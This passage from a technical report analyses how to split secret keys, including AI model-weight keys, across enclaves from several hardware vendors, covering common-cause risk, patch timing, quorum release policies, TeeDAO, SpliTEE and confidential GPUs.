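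The earlier calculations gave each vendor a 0.1 probability of being broken, independently of the others. Suppose instead that 0.02 of that 0.1 comes from causes that break all three at once. Each vendor's separate flaws then break it with a probability of about 0.08, and a 3-of-3 split falls with probability:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205

This is about 20 times the figure of 0.001 for independent failures, but still only about a fifth of the figure for a single vendor. In the next table, the shared part varies while each vendor's total stays at 0.1.

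| Probability of a cause that breaks all three | 3-of-3 split exposed | 2-of-3 split exposed | How much safer 3-of-3 is than one vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.028 | 51 times |
| 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 17 times |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.033 | 9 times |
| 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 5 times |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No safer |

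Even a small shared part can account for nearly all the risk to a 3-of-3 split. With a shared part of 0.02, adding a fourth vendor would lower the risk only from 0.0205 to 0.0200, so removing one common cause would reduce the risk far more than adding a vendor. The shared part also makes the choice between 3-of-3 and 2-of-3 matter less for secrecy. The 2-of-3 split is 28 times as likely to be compromised with full independence, but less than twice as likely with a shared part of 0.02. Since 2-of-3 still works if one share is lost, a strong common cause is a reason to prefer it.

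The model leaves out causes that break exactly two vendors. Any such cause defeats a 2-of-3 split but not a 3-of-3 split, which is still protected by the third vendor. For example, several of the memory-bus attacks have worked on both Intel and AMD but have not been shown on Nitro. The table therefore probably overstates the security of a 2-of-3 split.

No one has measured the shared part for enclaves, and doing so would be very hard. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for extremely reliable systems. Knight and Leveson could run a million tests, but only a handful of enclave designs exist, and researchers publish only a few attacks on them each year. Someone planning a split can still ask how large the shared part would have to be before the split was no longer worth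 doing. According to the table, a 3-of-3 split is still twice as safe as one vendor when the shared part is half the total risk.

### Patch windows, stockpiles and AI

A probability per period leaves out timing, which matters because an attacker can defeat the split only by holding enough shares that are valid at the same time. A break at one vendor stays useful until the vendor fixes the flaw and the holders then refresh their shares. Garcia and colleagues make a similar point about servers with different operating systems, where an attacker needs several unknown flaws and someone may fix one before the attacker finds the last.

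Suppose an attacker finds an average of *a* breaks per year for each vendor, and each break stays useful for *L* years. If breaks are rare, the attacker has a working break for a given vendor for about a fraction *aL* of the time. A 3-of-3 split fails when the attacker finds a new break for one vendor while still having working breaks for the other two, which happens about 3 × *a* × (*aL*)² times a year.

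| Breaks found per vendor per year | Each stays useful for | 3-of-3 split falls, times per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | One year | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | One month | 0.00002 |
| 1 | One month | 0.02 |
| 1 | One day | 0.00002 |

If a single vendor's enclave holds a secret, the first break exposes it, so quick patching can't protect it from an attacker who finds the flaw first. Quick patching greatly helps protect a split secret, but the risk also rises steeply with the attacker's speed. If attackers find flaws ten times as fast, they recover the split secret about a thousand times as often. Offsetting that would require patching and refreshing about 30 times as fast, within a day instead of a month.

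This matters because the leading AI models can now find unknown software flaws and build working attacks from them with little human help. It is less clear how much they speed up attacks on enclaves, since some of those attacks need physical equipment and long measurements. A model can search several vendors' firmware for the same kind of mistake and adapt an exploit for one design to another. Even if different hardware still needs different exploits, as Xu and colleagues assume, the second exploit may take much less work than the first. In the common-cause model, AI may raise both the total risk and the shared part of it.

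Vendors can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, but they still have to get the fixes onto machines, which took almost two months for earlier SGX flaws. Gorbenko and colleagues estimate that fixes came on average 127 days after disclosure for the most severe Windows flaws and 128 days for the least severe, though their method slightly overstates the delay. AI may speed up writing and testing patches, but operators still have to restart their servers, and no patch is coming for the memory-bus attacks.

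An attacker who stockpiles flaws can avoid the race. As long as nobody else finds a flaw, the vendor has no reason to fix it, so the attacker can wait until they have one for every vendor and then steal all the shares in an afternoon. If the attacker has a 0.1 probability of finding a flaw in each vendor's enclaves each year, and no flaws are fixed, the probability of having flaws for all three vendors after five years is (1 − 0.9⁵)³, or about 0.07. If each flaw lasted only a year, it would be about 0.01. Refreshing shares doesn't prevent this attack, because all the thefts fall within one refresh window.

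Flaws can survive for a long time. According to Gorbenko and colleagues, at least six of the flaws in the Windows file-sharing code that the 2017 WannaCry attack exploited dated back to Windows Server 2003 or Windows XP. If defenders use AI to search old code, stockpiled flaws should stay usable for less time, and this may be AI's main benefit for split keys.

### Shared parts outside the enclave

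Many common causes have nothing to do with the vendor's hardware, and the owner of the secret can do something about most of them:

- **Application code.** Signal's recovery service ran the same program on all three enclave types. Different programs help, but Knight and Leveson's results suggest that they will still share some mistakes.
- **Libraries.** Separately written programs may still use the same cryptography library, such as OpenSSL, or the same code for handling network messages.
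- **Compilers.** A compiler turns source code into the program that the enclave runs. One that an attacker has altered could insert a back door into every version, and attestation would accept it if the owner had approved the resulting measurement.
- **The specification.** Knight and Leveson used a specification that an earlier experiment had already tested. A mistake in the rules for releasing shares would affect every program that followed them correctly.
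- **Administrators.** One login may be enough to approve new code or change the release rules at all three operators.

Writing a separate program for each vendor used to be too expensive for most projects. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have cut the cost enough that people are experimenting again with writing many versions of a program from one specification. But in Littlewood and Miller's terms, three programs from the same model are like three programs from one method, and they may well fail on the same inputs. Using different models, programming languages, libraries and reviewers for each version would be better.

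Using separate administrators requires no new technology. Each operator could require its own staff to approve any change to the code or the release rules, so that no single login works at all three. Urgent patches would then need three approvals, so known flaws would stay open longer.

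## TeeDAO and quorum rules for releasing key shares

Requiring each operator to approve changes separately is still unusual. Most companies that use enclaves leave both the key and the rules for releasing it to a single cloud service. The service checks an enclave's attestation against a policy, a list of conditions set by the key's owner, and lets the enclave use the key if they are met. A quorum rule gives this decision to several share holders, who each check the attestation themselves. In TeeDAO, a research prototype from June 2026, the enclaves also vote on which of them may keep holding shares.

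### One service and one policy

On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the owner creates a key in Key Vault, marks it as exportable and attaches a release policy. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes the rest of the process. The application in the enclave sends its attestation to another Microsoft service, Azure Attestation, which checks it and returns a signed token. The token contains claims, such as that the machine is an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine. Key Vault releases the key if the claims match the policy. It accepts tokens only from Azure Attestation, so customers can't choose another verifier.

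Amazon's Key Management Service keeps the key and uses it on the enclave's behalf, for instance to decrypt a smaller key that protects the data. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* shows how an owner can limit such use to an enclave image with a particular hash.

Google's Confidential Space is for organisations that want to analyse their data together without showing it to each other. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview*, each data owner sets the conditions for its own data, and neither the program's author nor the person running it can change them. Data owners can also choose who checks the attestation. Google's service checks AMD and Intel machines, and Intel's checks TDX machines. Google Cloud offers Intel's service to customers who want a verifier independent of the infrastructure provider, but Intel is then checking processors it designed.

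In each case, one company's mistake or one break-in can defeat the policy. Anyone who could sign tokens as Azure Attestation could satisfy every policy that accepts those tokens. To obtain a key, they would then need only a login with permission to release it. Microsoft runs Azure Attestation inside an enclave, which gives some protection against its own staff but makes the check depend on one more enclave.

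Whoever controls the policy can also give the key away. Microsoft's *KeyReleasePolicy interface* has an option to make a policy immutable. Nobody can then loosen or tighten it, so the owner would have to replace the key to require a newer firmware version. On AWS, an authorised user can add a permission through a "grant", which Amazon describes as leaving the key's policy unchanged. Someone who reviews only the policy could miss a grant that has no attestation condition.

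Leaving out a simple check is dangerous too. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists a field that shows whether a machine is running a debug image. A data owner who forgets to check it could release data to a program that someone can inspect as it runs. Taiko's contract also lacked a check of this kind.

### Several holders who check for themselves

In the quorum form, no single service has the whole key, and each holder does its own check before releasing its share. If three organisations hold a 2-of-3 split, for example, an enclave must pass the checks of at least two of them to get the key.

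1. Each holder sends the enclave a fresh random number.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of keys and requests an attestation that covers its public key and the three random numbers.
3. Each holder checks the vendor's signatures, looks for its own random number and compares the attestation with its own copy of the policy.
4. A holder that accepts the attestation encrypts its share to the enclave's public key and sends it.
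5. With two shares, the enclave rebuilds the key.

An administrator who loosens the policy at one organisation affects only one share. A bug in one holder's checking software also affects only one share, as long as the other holders use different software.

Google's tokens could already support part of this. A token has room for six random numbers, and Google Cloud explains how outside companies can verify the token, so up to six holders could check the same one. But they would all be relying on Google's judgment of the hardware. To judge it themselves, they would need the original evidence from the processor.

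Turnkey, a cryptocurrency wallet company, uses a quorum in practice. Mostov explains in a company blog post, *Trusted Execution Environments are secure*, that each share holder verifies the enclave's attestation before sending its share. New code also needs approval from several people. However, all the enclaves run on Amazon's Nitro, and the first one to rebuild the key automatically passes it to other approved enclaves. The quorum therefore protects against a dishonest Turnkey employee but not against a flaw in Nitro.

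*Establishing a Secure Sharing Environment Using Partial Cryptographic Keys* (Rashid, 2025) proposes a scheme with a similar weakness. Each participant attests several enclaves and sends its part of the key to all of them. Each enclave then combines the parts, so every enclave holds a full copy of the key.

*GroupTEE* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead has a single certificate authority verify every enclave in a group, so each enclave produces only one attestation per session rather than one for every other member. This is efficient, but everyone has to trust the authority and assume that no enclave is broken. IPTF, a group within the Ethereum project, calls a single enclave "a single point of compromise" in its guidance for financial institutions, and expects them to spread keys over several operators and vendors for anything beyond a pilot.

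A quorum of holders gives no protection against a forged attestation. If an attacker has extracted an Intel attestation key, as the TEE.fail researchers did, a quote forged with that key passes every holder's check, and they all send their shares. The key also has to be split among the recipients, with enclaves from different vendors each keeping one threshold share. A forged Intel attestation then yields only the shares intended for Intel enclaves, and the policy has to keep the number of those shares below the threshold.

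### An example policy

A policy for giving a share to a new enclave, e, could look like this:

```
give a share to enclave e only if
    code(e) is on the approved list for vendor(e)
    and debug mode is off
    and firmware(e) >= minimum[vendor(e)]
    and the attestation contains this holder's random number
    and the vendor's revocation data is at most 7 days old
    and shares held by vendor(e), including this one, <= k - 1
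```

Even a fresh attestation could come from firmware that the vendor has since rejected, so the policy also limits the age of the revocation data. The last condition limits the number of shares per vendor, so that breaking one vendor's enclaves never gives an attacker enough to reconstruct the key. In a 2-of-3 split, the limit is one share per vendor.

Azure's policies can express the conditions on code and firmware, because Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* includes operators such as "equals" and "greater". But each comparison checks a claim about one machine, so a policy can't count how many shares a vendor's enclaves already hold.

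Separate holders would also struggle to enforce the cap. If two Intel enclaves apply at the same time, some holders may see one request first and some the other, and together they could admit both. To prevent this, the holders need a common record of who has a share and an agreed order for changes to it, both of which TeeDAO's voting provides.

### Comparing evidence from different vendors

Each vendor needs its own minimum firmware version because the numbering systems are unrelated. The evidence also differs in other ways. The table compares what the cloud companies' documentation and sample policies use, and its Azure entries draw on Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing*.

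| Enclave | What identifies the code | What indicates the version | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX on Azure | Hash of the enclave program, or the key that signed it | A version number that the program's developer sets | Microsoft |
| AMD SEV-SNP on Azure | For containers, a hash of their configuration | Microsoft's verdict that the machine is compliant | Microsoft |
| Amazon Nitro | Hash of the enclave image | No separate condition | Amazon |
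| Intel TDX on Google Cloud | Hash of the container image | Status and date of the platform's firmware | Google or Intel |

Microsoft's basic sample for an AMD virtual machine does not check the code. It would match any compliant SEV-SNP machine on Azure, so the key's safety would depend on the login sent with the request. One of the SGX samples checks only who signed the program, so it also accepts an old version with a known bug.

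Hashes also differ in how much of the system they cover. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains that on TDX, one measurement covers the firmware that starts the virtual machine, and separate ones cover the rest of the start-up process. A verifier that checked only the first would not verify the operating system. A vendor's own verdict also needs interpretation. Intel warns that a fully patched SGX machine may not be rated "UpToDate", because the same processor can run in configurations that differ in security.

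The Internet Engineering Task Force's *RFC 9334* (January 2023) defines the roles involved. An Attester produces Evidence about itself, a Verifier appraises it and produces an Attestation Result, and a Relying Party uses the result to decide whether to trust the Attester. On Azure, these are the enclave, Azure Attestation and Key Vault. The RFC also describes two ways to pass the messages. In the passport model, which Azure uses, the Attester gets a result from the Verifier and shows it to the Relying Party. In the background-check model, the Relying Party receives the Evidence and sends it to the Verifier for appraisal. A share holder in a quorum is a Relying Party, and it should also run its own Verifier.

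RFC 9334 defines a shared vocabulary but leaves the content of the Evidence to the vendors. *RFC 9711* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues) defines a standard token for claims. A common format for reference values, which a Verifier compares with the Evidence, was in the working group's last round of comments in spring 2026, according to IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*. *EAT Attestation Results* (Voit, Trofimov and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a "trustworthiness vector" that presents results from different hardware in the same form.

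A common form would make policies shorter, but the Verifier still has to decide, when it fills in the vector, whether an AMD machine at one patch level is as safe as an Intel machine at another. If all the holders use the same Verifier, its mistakes become common-mode failures.

### From disclosure to revocation

Raising the minimum firmware version blocks vulnerable machines only after the vendor has published a fix and operators have installed it. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* notes that everyone involved has to deploy the update before attestation can reflect it. Until then, a key-share holder must either refuse every machine of that type or accept machines with a publicly known flaw.

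When Intel fixes a flaw, it publishes new data for checking quotes, but a verifier that requests the default "standard" data keeps getting the older set for 12 months. It has to request "early" data to get the newest. Fortanix, which sells enclave software, reports that outdated data used to stay valid for up to six weeks, but that this rose to six months for the March 2024 update and 12 months for the November 2024 update. Fortanix points out that a cloud company could delay a security update for a year without its customers being able to tell. Fortanix has an interest in selling a stricter service, but Intel's own instructions confirm the 12 months. Intel has since numbered its data sets, so a verifier can request the one for a particular update.

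Choosing "early" data doesn't help if the cloud company is the verifier and follows its own schedule. Google's token for TDX machines includes a firmware status, but Google Cloud says this status reflects Intel's values when Google began rolling out the firmware. The status does not guarantee that the machines have stayed up to date since then.

Holders in a quorum can choose different levels of strictness, and the threshold determines whose policy takes effect. Suppose that after a disclosure one holder starts refusing unpatched machines within a day, another after 90 days and a third after a year. A 3-of-3 split stops releasing the key to those machines within a day, because a single refusal is enough. A 2-of-3 split stops after 90 days, when the second holder refuses. In general, a k-of-n split stops releasing the key once n − k + 1 holders refuse. A low threshold keeps the key available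 when one holder is too strict, but it lets lenient holders outvote a careful one.

A vendor can act faster against a single stolen attestation key. The TEE.fail researchers set up a bot that forged quotes with a genuine key. Intel told verifiers to fetch revocation lists issued after 9 November, which should make those quotes fail. The researchers' sample verification tool still accepted them because it used a stored copy of the old list. If an attacker keeps an extracted key secret, Intel has no reason to revoke it.

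Revocation only stops future releases, so the holders should refresh their shares at the same time.

### How TeeDAO's committee works

Xu and colleagues built TeeDAO to link revocation and share refresh. The name refers to decentralised autonomous organisations, blockchain-based groups that make decisions by voting under rules written in software. TeeDAO's members are enclaves that store a secret as shares, and a single record determines which of them may vote, hold a share and take part in computations.

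A committee has n = 3t + 1 nodes and is meant to survive an attacker who controls up to t of them at any time. Any t + 1 shares rebuild the secret, so k = t + 1. A decision needs 2t + 1 votes. As in Signal's modified Raft, any two groups of that size have at least one honest node in common, and an honest node will not approve contradictory decisions.

When a vendor discloses a flaw, the committee responds as follows:

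1. Each node regularly fetches the vendors' revocation data and compares it with the versions that the other nodes reported. It classes each node as trusted, revoked or, if its evidence is too old to check, expired.
2. A node that finds a revoked member sends the evidence to the current leader, which proposes an eviction.
3. The other nodes check the evidence themselves and vote. If the leader omits evidence or makes an invalid proposal, they reject it and eventually choose a new leader.
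4. After the vote, the remaining nodes create new shares for the new committee. The evicted node's old share no longer combines with them.
5. Once its operator has patched it, the evicted node can apply to return. The others help it calculate a new share without rebuilding the secret.

The committee can also evict a node that breaks the protocol, for instance by sending contradictory messages. The accuser has to supply the signed messages as evidence, and if the evidence fails, the leader adds the accuser to the list of suspects. The nodes refresh their shares from time to time, even when membership stays the same.

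No single administrator can add or remove a member, which addresses the weakness in the cloud services' policies. But TeeDAO can't respond to a flaw that nobody has disclosed, and Xu and colleagues assume that vendors eventually publish every flaw. If the nodes used Intel's "standard" data, they would treat a vulnerable Intel node as trusted for up to a year.

### Shares per machine and shares per vendor

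TeeDAO sets its threshold as a number of machines. A committee of 61 nodes has t = 20, so an attacker needs 21 shares. TeeDAO runs on only three types of enclave: Intel SGX, Intel TDX and CSV, from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon. If 61 nodes are divided among three types, at least one type has 21 or more, so a single flaw in that type could expose the secret.

With three types, at least one type has t + 1 or more nodes at every committee size, because three types with at most t nodes each make only 3t nodes, one fewer than the committee needs. In both mixed committees that Xu and colleagues tested, the TDX nodes alone held enough shares.

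| Committee | Shares needed | SGX | CSV | TDX | Intel in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nodes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 nodes | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Xu and colleagues write that TeeDAO tolerates the full compromise of any enclave type, but neither of these committees does. The design limits the number of nodes of each type and requires the committee to reject any change that exceeds the limit, but the paper never specifies the limit's value. The proof that TeeDAO keeps running requires a limit of at most t, which no committee made up of these three types can meet.

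A flaw in the largest type could also prevent the committee from responding. If that type has t + 1 nodes, the others have only 2t votes, one short of the 2t + 1 they need for an eviction. An attacker who controlled the vulnerable nodes could block the eviction by refusing to vote.

A fourth type would solve both problems if it were independent of the other three. But four vendors are necessary only because the nodes vote. Suppose each of three vendors has c nodes. The secret is safe from a flaw in one vendor's enclaves if k is greater than c, and the owner can still recover it without that vendor if k is at most 2c. With two nodes per vendor, k could be 3 or 4. Three independent vendors are therefore enough to protect a key if people or other systems decide on the membership.

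The owner can split the key twice, first among the vendors and then each vendor's share among that vendor's machines. The threshold then applies to vendors rather than machines, because a vendor's enclaves together never hold more than one share from the first split, however many machines the vendor adds. Signal's three domains had a similar structure, but each domain copied its keys to all of its machines instead of splitting them.

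Setting TeeDAO's limit to t would also help protect against forgery. An attacker with one extracted Intel attestation key could apply to join with any number of invented TDX nodes, and honest members would accept their evidence. The limit would leave the invented nodes one share short of the number needed to recover the secret.

### Are the three types independent?

All this assumes that a flaw affects only one type of enclave. Xu and colleagues explicitly assume that flaws in distinct implementations are uncorrelated. They define an implementation as a specific version of a type of enclave, so two TDX machines with different firmware could count as distinct. Treating them as distinct is reasonable for a flaw that the newer version fixes, but not for one that both versions contain.

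The assumption is weak even between types, because Intel makes two of the three. TDX relies on an SGX enclave to sign its quotes, and TEE.fail and DDRop worked on both. If one cause breaks both Intel designs, the attacker gets five of the seven shares in the larger test committee. No threshold can fix this, because k would have to be at least 6 to keep the secret from that attacker and at most 2 to recover it without any Intel nodes.

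Hygon's processors descend from a design it licensed from AMD, a connection that Xu and colleagues don't discuss. The committees they tested contain no AMD nodes, so the connection causes no overlap there, but it matters when choosing a fourth enclave type. AMD's SEV-SNP might share flaws with Hygon's CSV, and it is unclear how much of AMD's enclave design CSV retains. Nitro or Arm's CCA would probably be a safer addition, and replacing SGX with one of them would be better than keeping two Intel types.

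### What TeeDAO costs

Xu and colleagues compare TeeDAO with two systems that run outside enclaves. HotStuff, the voting protocol TeeDAO is built on, does not store secrets. COBRA stores secrets as shares, and TeeDAO uses its resharing method. With 61 nodes, a committee of only TDX machines handled 1.8 times as many writes per second as COBRA, and a committee of SGX machines handled 1.6 times as many. With four nodes, the TDX committee was almost five times as fast as COBRA. COBRA was slower mainly because it uses a more complex voting protocol and its software often has to wait for locks, so these results don't show that enclaves make secret sharing faster. The TDX committee handled 54% as many writes as HotStuff with four nodes and 20% as many with 61.

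Mixing the types reduces speed somewhat because the slowest nodes delay each vote. The mixed seven-node committee handled 20,700 writes per second, compared with 33,500 for seven TDX nodes and 14,400 for seven SGX nodes. Removing a node and resharing took 5.5 seconds. In a 31-node TDX committee with 1,000 stored secrets, creating the new shares took about 36 seconds, and a much larger store could take longer. Resharing is still very quick compared with the months that may pass before a vendor's data marks a machine as vulnerable.

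TeeDAO can also compute on its shares. Xu and colleagues ran standard tasks on four and seven TDX nodes and compared the running times with those of ordinary secret-shared computation. TeeDAO added less than 10% to the running time for most tasks, including AES encryption, and at most 18% for logistic regression, a simple form of machine learning. These figures don't include the overhead of secret-shared computation itself, which is usually far slower than running the same program normally.

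Round trips between the test machines took only 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds, which is typical of a single data centre. Between operators in different cities, they would take tens or hundreds of times longer, and each vote takes several rounds of messages. The published speeds therefore apply to a setup where one operator with an interposer might reach every node.

### SpliTEE and the price of a faster key

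Storing a secret for years requires all of TeeDAO's mechanisms, but a company that only wants to sign or decrypt with a threshold key can use a simpler system. *Performance and Security of TEE-Based Threshold Cryptography* (Haller, Leinweber and colleagues, 2026) measures how much enclaves can speed up these operations. The paper's software library, SpliTEE, offers three versions of each operation.

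In the standard version, without enclaves, each party computes a partial result from its share and the others have to check it. This is slow because the check must not reveal the share. For one common signature scheme, checking a partial result takes about 4.5 milliseconds, compared with less than 0.05 milliseconds for an ordinary signature.

In the split-key version, each enclave holds a share of the key and attaches an ordinary signature to its partial result. The other parties check that signature. In the common-key version, every enclave holds the whole key, but its program does not use the key until t + 1 parties have approved the request.

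| | Split key | Common key |
|---|---|---|
| Each enclave holds | One share | The whole key |
| Signing, compared with the standard version | 2.2 to 4 times faster | 20.7 to 27.5 times faster |
| Decryption, compared with the standard version | 1.2 to 2.5 times faster | 1.4 to 2.2 times faster |
| Breaking one enclave exposes the key | No | Yes |

The common key is a replicated key, as defined earlier. Only the program enforces its threshold, so an attacker who breaks one enclave can ignore it. For signing, the common-key version gives up the whole benefit of splitting but is much faster. For decryption, it gains very little speed, and when t is 16 or more, the split-key version is slightly faster.

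In the split-key version, a broken enclave can't expose the key, but it can sign a false partial result, which makes the combined result wrong. The parties notice this and try different combinations of t + 1 results until one works. With three parties and t = 1, there are only three pairs to try, but with 33 parties and t = 16, there could be more than a billion combinations. This method suits a key split among a few vendors much better than one split among dozens of machines.

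Haller and colleagues recommend the split-key version for typical systems in which attacks on enclaves are possible but rare. They measured both versions only on Intel SGX, with servers on a fast local network. They expect the largest gains where computing power, not the network, limits speed. When three cloud companies share a 2-of-3 key, the network is the limit. Partial results take milliseconds to check, but messages between the companies' data centres may take tens of milliseconds, so even the common key would save little time.

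## Releasing the key of a large model to confidential GPUs

Enclaves can sign with a split key without rebuilding it, but the chips that run a large AI model need the actual weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data, as too immature to run AI models at the necessary speed and scale. Computing on shares of the weights is also far slower than ordinary computation. In practice, the holders of the key shares have to release the key so that a machine can decrypt the weights, and the security of the weights then depends on that machine.

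### From encrypted storage to GPU memory

This example uses a model with 397 billion parameters stored at one byte each, or 397 GB. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need five of them. The steps below follow the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic and the account of GPU attestation in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The paper uses a single key service, which this example replaces with three share holders.

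1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key and puts the files in ordinary cloud storage. It encrypts the data key with a second key, the wrapping key, and gives three holders a 2-of-3 split of the wrapping key.
2. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The program inside is a generic loader that contains no secrets and can run many different models.
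3. The GPU produces a hardware report. Trust in the report derives from a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture. NVIDIA's attestation service compares the report and the CPU's measurements with reference values.
4. The virtual machine creates a fresh pair of keys and sends each holder the public one, together with the attestations.
5. Each holder checks the attestations against its own policy and encrypts its contribution to that public key.
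6. The virtual machine combines two contributions, recovers the data key and decrypts the weights.
7. It encrypts the weights again for the GPU and places them in a bounce buffer, a staging area in memory for encrypted transfers. The GPU decrypts them into its own memory, where they stay for as long as the model runs.

The wrapping key never has to exist in one place if the developer wraps the data key with a public-key method like the one Secret Network's users encrypt with. In the same notation, s is the wrapping key. The developer encrypts the data key with an AES key derived from uS and stores U beside the result. Unwrapping the data key then requires sU, which the holders can compute from their shares.

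In the earlier 2-of-3 sharing of s = 11 modulo 17, the first holder's share is 16 and the third's is 9, with weights of 10 and 8. On a toy curve where the multiples of a point repeat every 17 steps, the first holder sends 10 × 16 × U = 7U and the third sends 8 × 9 × U = 4U. The virtual machine adds them to get 11U, which is sU. On a real curve, it can't work out the shares from these contributions. It gets the data key for this model but nothing that decrypts another model's files.

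Splitting the key this way adds almost nothing to start-up time. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, which adds no delay to individual requests. Signal's phones needed about a third of a second to recover a secret from three clouds, whereas loading 397 GB takes 40 seconds even at 10 GB per second. But if the machine is checked only once and the vendor discloses a flaw the next day, the machine keeps the weights until someone shuts it down.

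### What the split still protects

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats that its confidential virtual machines don't protect against, including physical attacks, side channels, vulnerable code inside the virtual machine and a compromised administrator of the key-release service. Splitting the key helps protect against a compromised administrator.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example in which an attacker takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key's policy and decrypts the weights. The developer can prevent this by running a key service on its own machine, but then it has to secure that machine and write correct code for checking attestations. It can also keep the key service inside the enclave that runs the model. A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND effectively requires this for the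 two highest of its five security levels, which it recommends for models with dangerous capabilities.

With a split key, the three holders can have separate administrators, so no single account is enough to decrypt the weights. The holders also control who may start the model. A developer could give one share to its security team, one to the team that runs the model and one to an outside body, and require any two to approve starting a new copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service of a particularly risky model offline except when an approved machine needs to start, and the holders could keep their shares offline in the same way.

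None of this protects the weights while they are in use. The CPU enclave has the data key and decrypts all the weights, and the GPU holds them while it runs the model, so breaking either one can expose them. Suppose again that an attacker has an independent 0.1 probability of breaking each vendor's hardware, and that the model runs on an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs.

| Where the key is | Weights exposed if the model is only stored | Weights exposed if the model is running |
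|---|---|---|
| Whole, in an Intel enclave | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Whole, in an AMD enclave | 0.1 | 0.271 |
| 2-of-3 split over Intel, AMD and Amazon | 0.028 | 0.198 |

For a running model, splitting the key is slightly worse than keeping the whole key with the vendor whose processor already runs the model, because an attacker can also get the key by breaking AMD and Amazon. Splitting is still better than adding a third vendor to hold the whole key. The split is most useful against hardware flaws for weights that nobody is running, such as backups, retired versions and models awaiting release.

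One alternative, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call end-to-end parameter transfer, would release the key to the GPU itself, so that the CPU vendor's hardware only forwards encrypted data. If the GPU could also attest itself without relying on the CPU, the probability for the running model would fall from 0.198 to about 0.125. NVIDIA's published design instead releases the key to the virtual machine on the CPU.

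The CPU is a weakness. HyperTheft extracted model weights from AMD's enclaves, and Unmitigated Risk describes how TDXRay reconstructed users' prompts word for word from an Intel enclave by tracking which parts of memory were used by the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for the model. An attacker may not need to touch the developer's machine, since the TEE.fail researchers used a forged Intel quote to pass off another computer's GPU as their own.

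### Which confidential hardware is available

To run a large model this way, a developer needs chips with a confidential mode, someone other than the operator to check the chips' attestations, and a way to join several chips without exposing the traffic between them. NVIDIA's hardware has improved most in joining chips securely.

| Hardware | Who can check the attestation | Can outsiders rent it? | How many chips can work together |
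|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | NVIDIA, or the customer with NVIDIA's software | Yes | One, or eight in a special mode |
| NVIDIA B200 and B300 | NVIDIA's service | Yes | Up to eight |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | NVIDIA's service | Unclear | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |
| Apple's own servers | Users' devices, against a public log | Apple runs them for its own AI features | Not stated |

The H100 and H200 belong to Hopper, the first of three NVIDIA generations with a confidential mode. According to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, their ordinary confidential mode covers one GPU, and a separate mode called Protected PCIe covers several. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory, enough for the model in the example. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of mid-2025 at up to a few trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model with two trillion would need at least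 four such servers.

The B200 and B300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell. They encrypt traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, so up to eight can share a model in the full confidential mode. However, NVIDIA lists the RTX PRO 6000, a smaller Blackwell GPU, for single-GPU use only.

The third-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 fills a rack. NVIDIA describes it as one security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat calls it the first platform to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. A share holder has to check far more evidence before it releases a share to a system this size. In the programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), NVIDIA's speakers say it is a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and network switches as one system.

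NVIDIA makes both the CPUs and the GPUs in Rubin's rack, so the weights no longer depend on a second company's signing keys. The risk from design errors may not fall much, because the CPUs and GPUs are still different chips with their own flaws. A share holder also can no longer compare evidence from two companies.

Developers can choose from more operators than GPU vendors. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale support NVIDIA's confidential computing. Google is extending its support to machines with the GB300 NVL72, a rack of Blackwell GPUs. Google Cloud also rents out smaller Confidential G4 machines, which attest both the CPU and the GPU. A developer can therefore run replicas with several operators, but a flaw in NVIDIA's confidential mode could expose every replica.

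Apple has run its Private Cloud Compute on its own chips since 2024. Users' phones send data only to servers whose measurements appear in a public log, and outside researchers can inspect the software. The public can check these servers more thoroughly than most confidential clouds, but another developer can't simply rent them for its own model.

The table leaves out AMD's and Intel's accelerators, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, though these may also have a confidential mode. An attestation that only the operator can check would be a serious drawback for a developer looking for a second vendor, particularly with Google or Amazon, which would be both vendor and operator.

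An accelerator without its own confidential mode may still be usable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attaching one to a CPU enclave, for instance by letting only the enclave's processor cores reach it. They warn that this is not fully secure, because the data crosses from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. Someone with an interposer on that connection could copy the weights as they load.

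### What the confidential mode costs

NVIDIA published the most detailed recent measurements in July 2026. It ran Qwen3.5-397B, a model of the size used in the example, on a server with B300 GPUs and Intel TDX, with the confidential mode on and off. The table shows how much the confidential mode reduced throughput, measured in tokens (pieces of text) per second per GPU.

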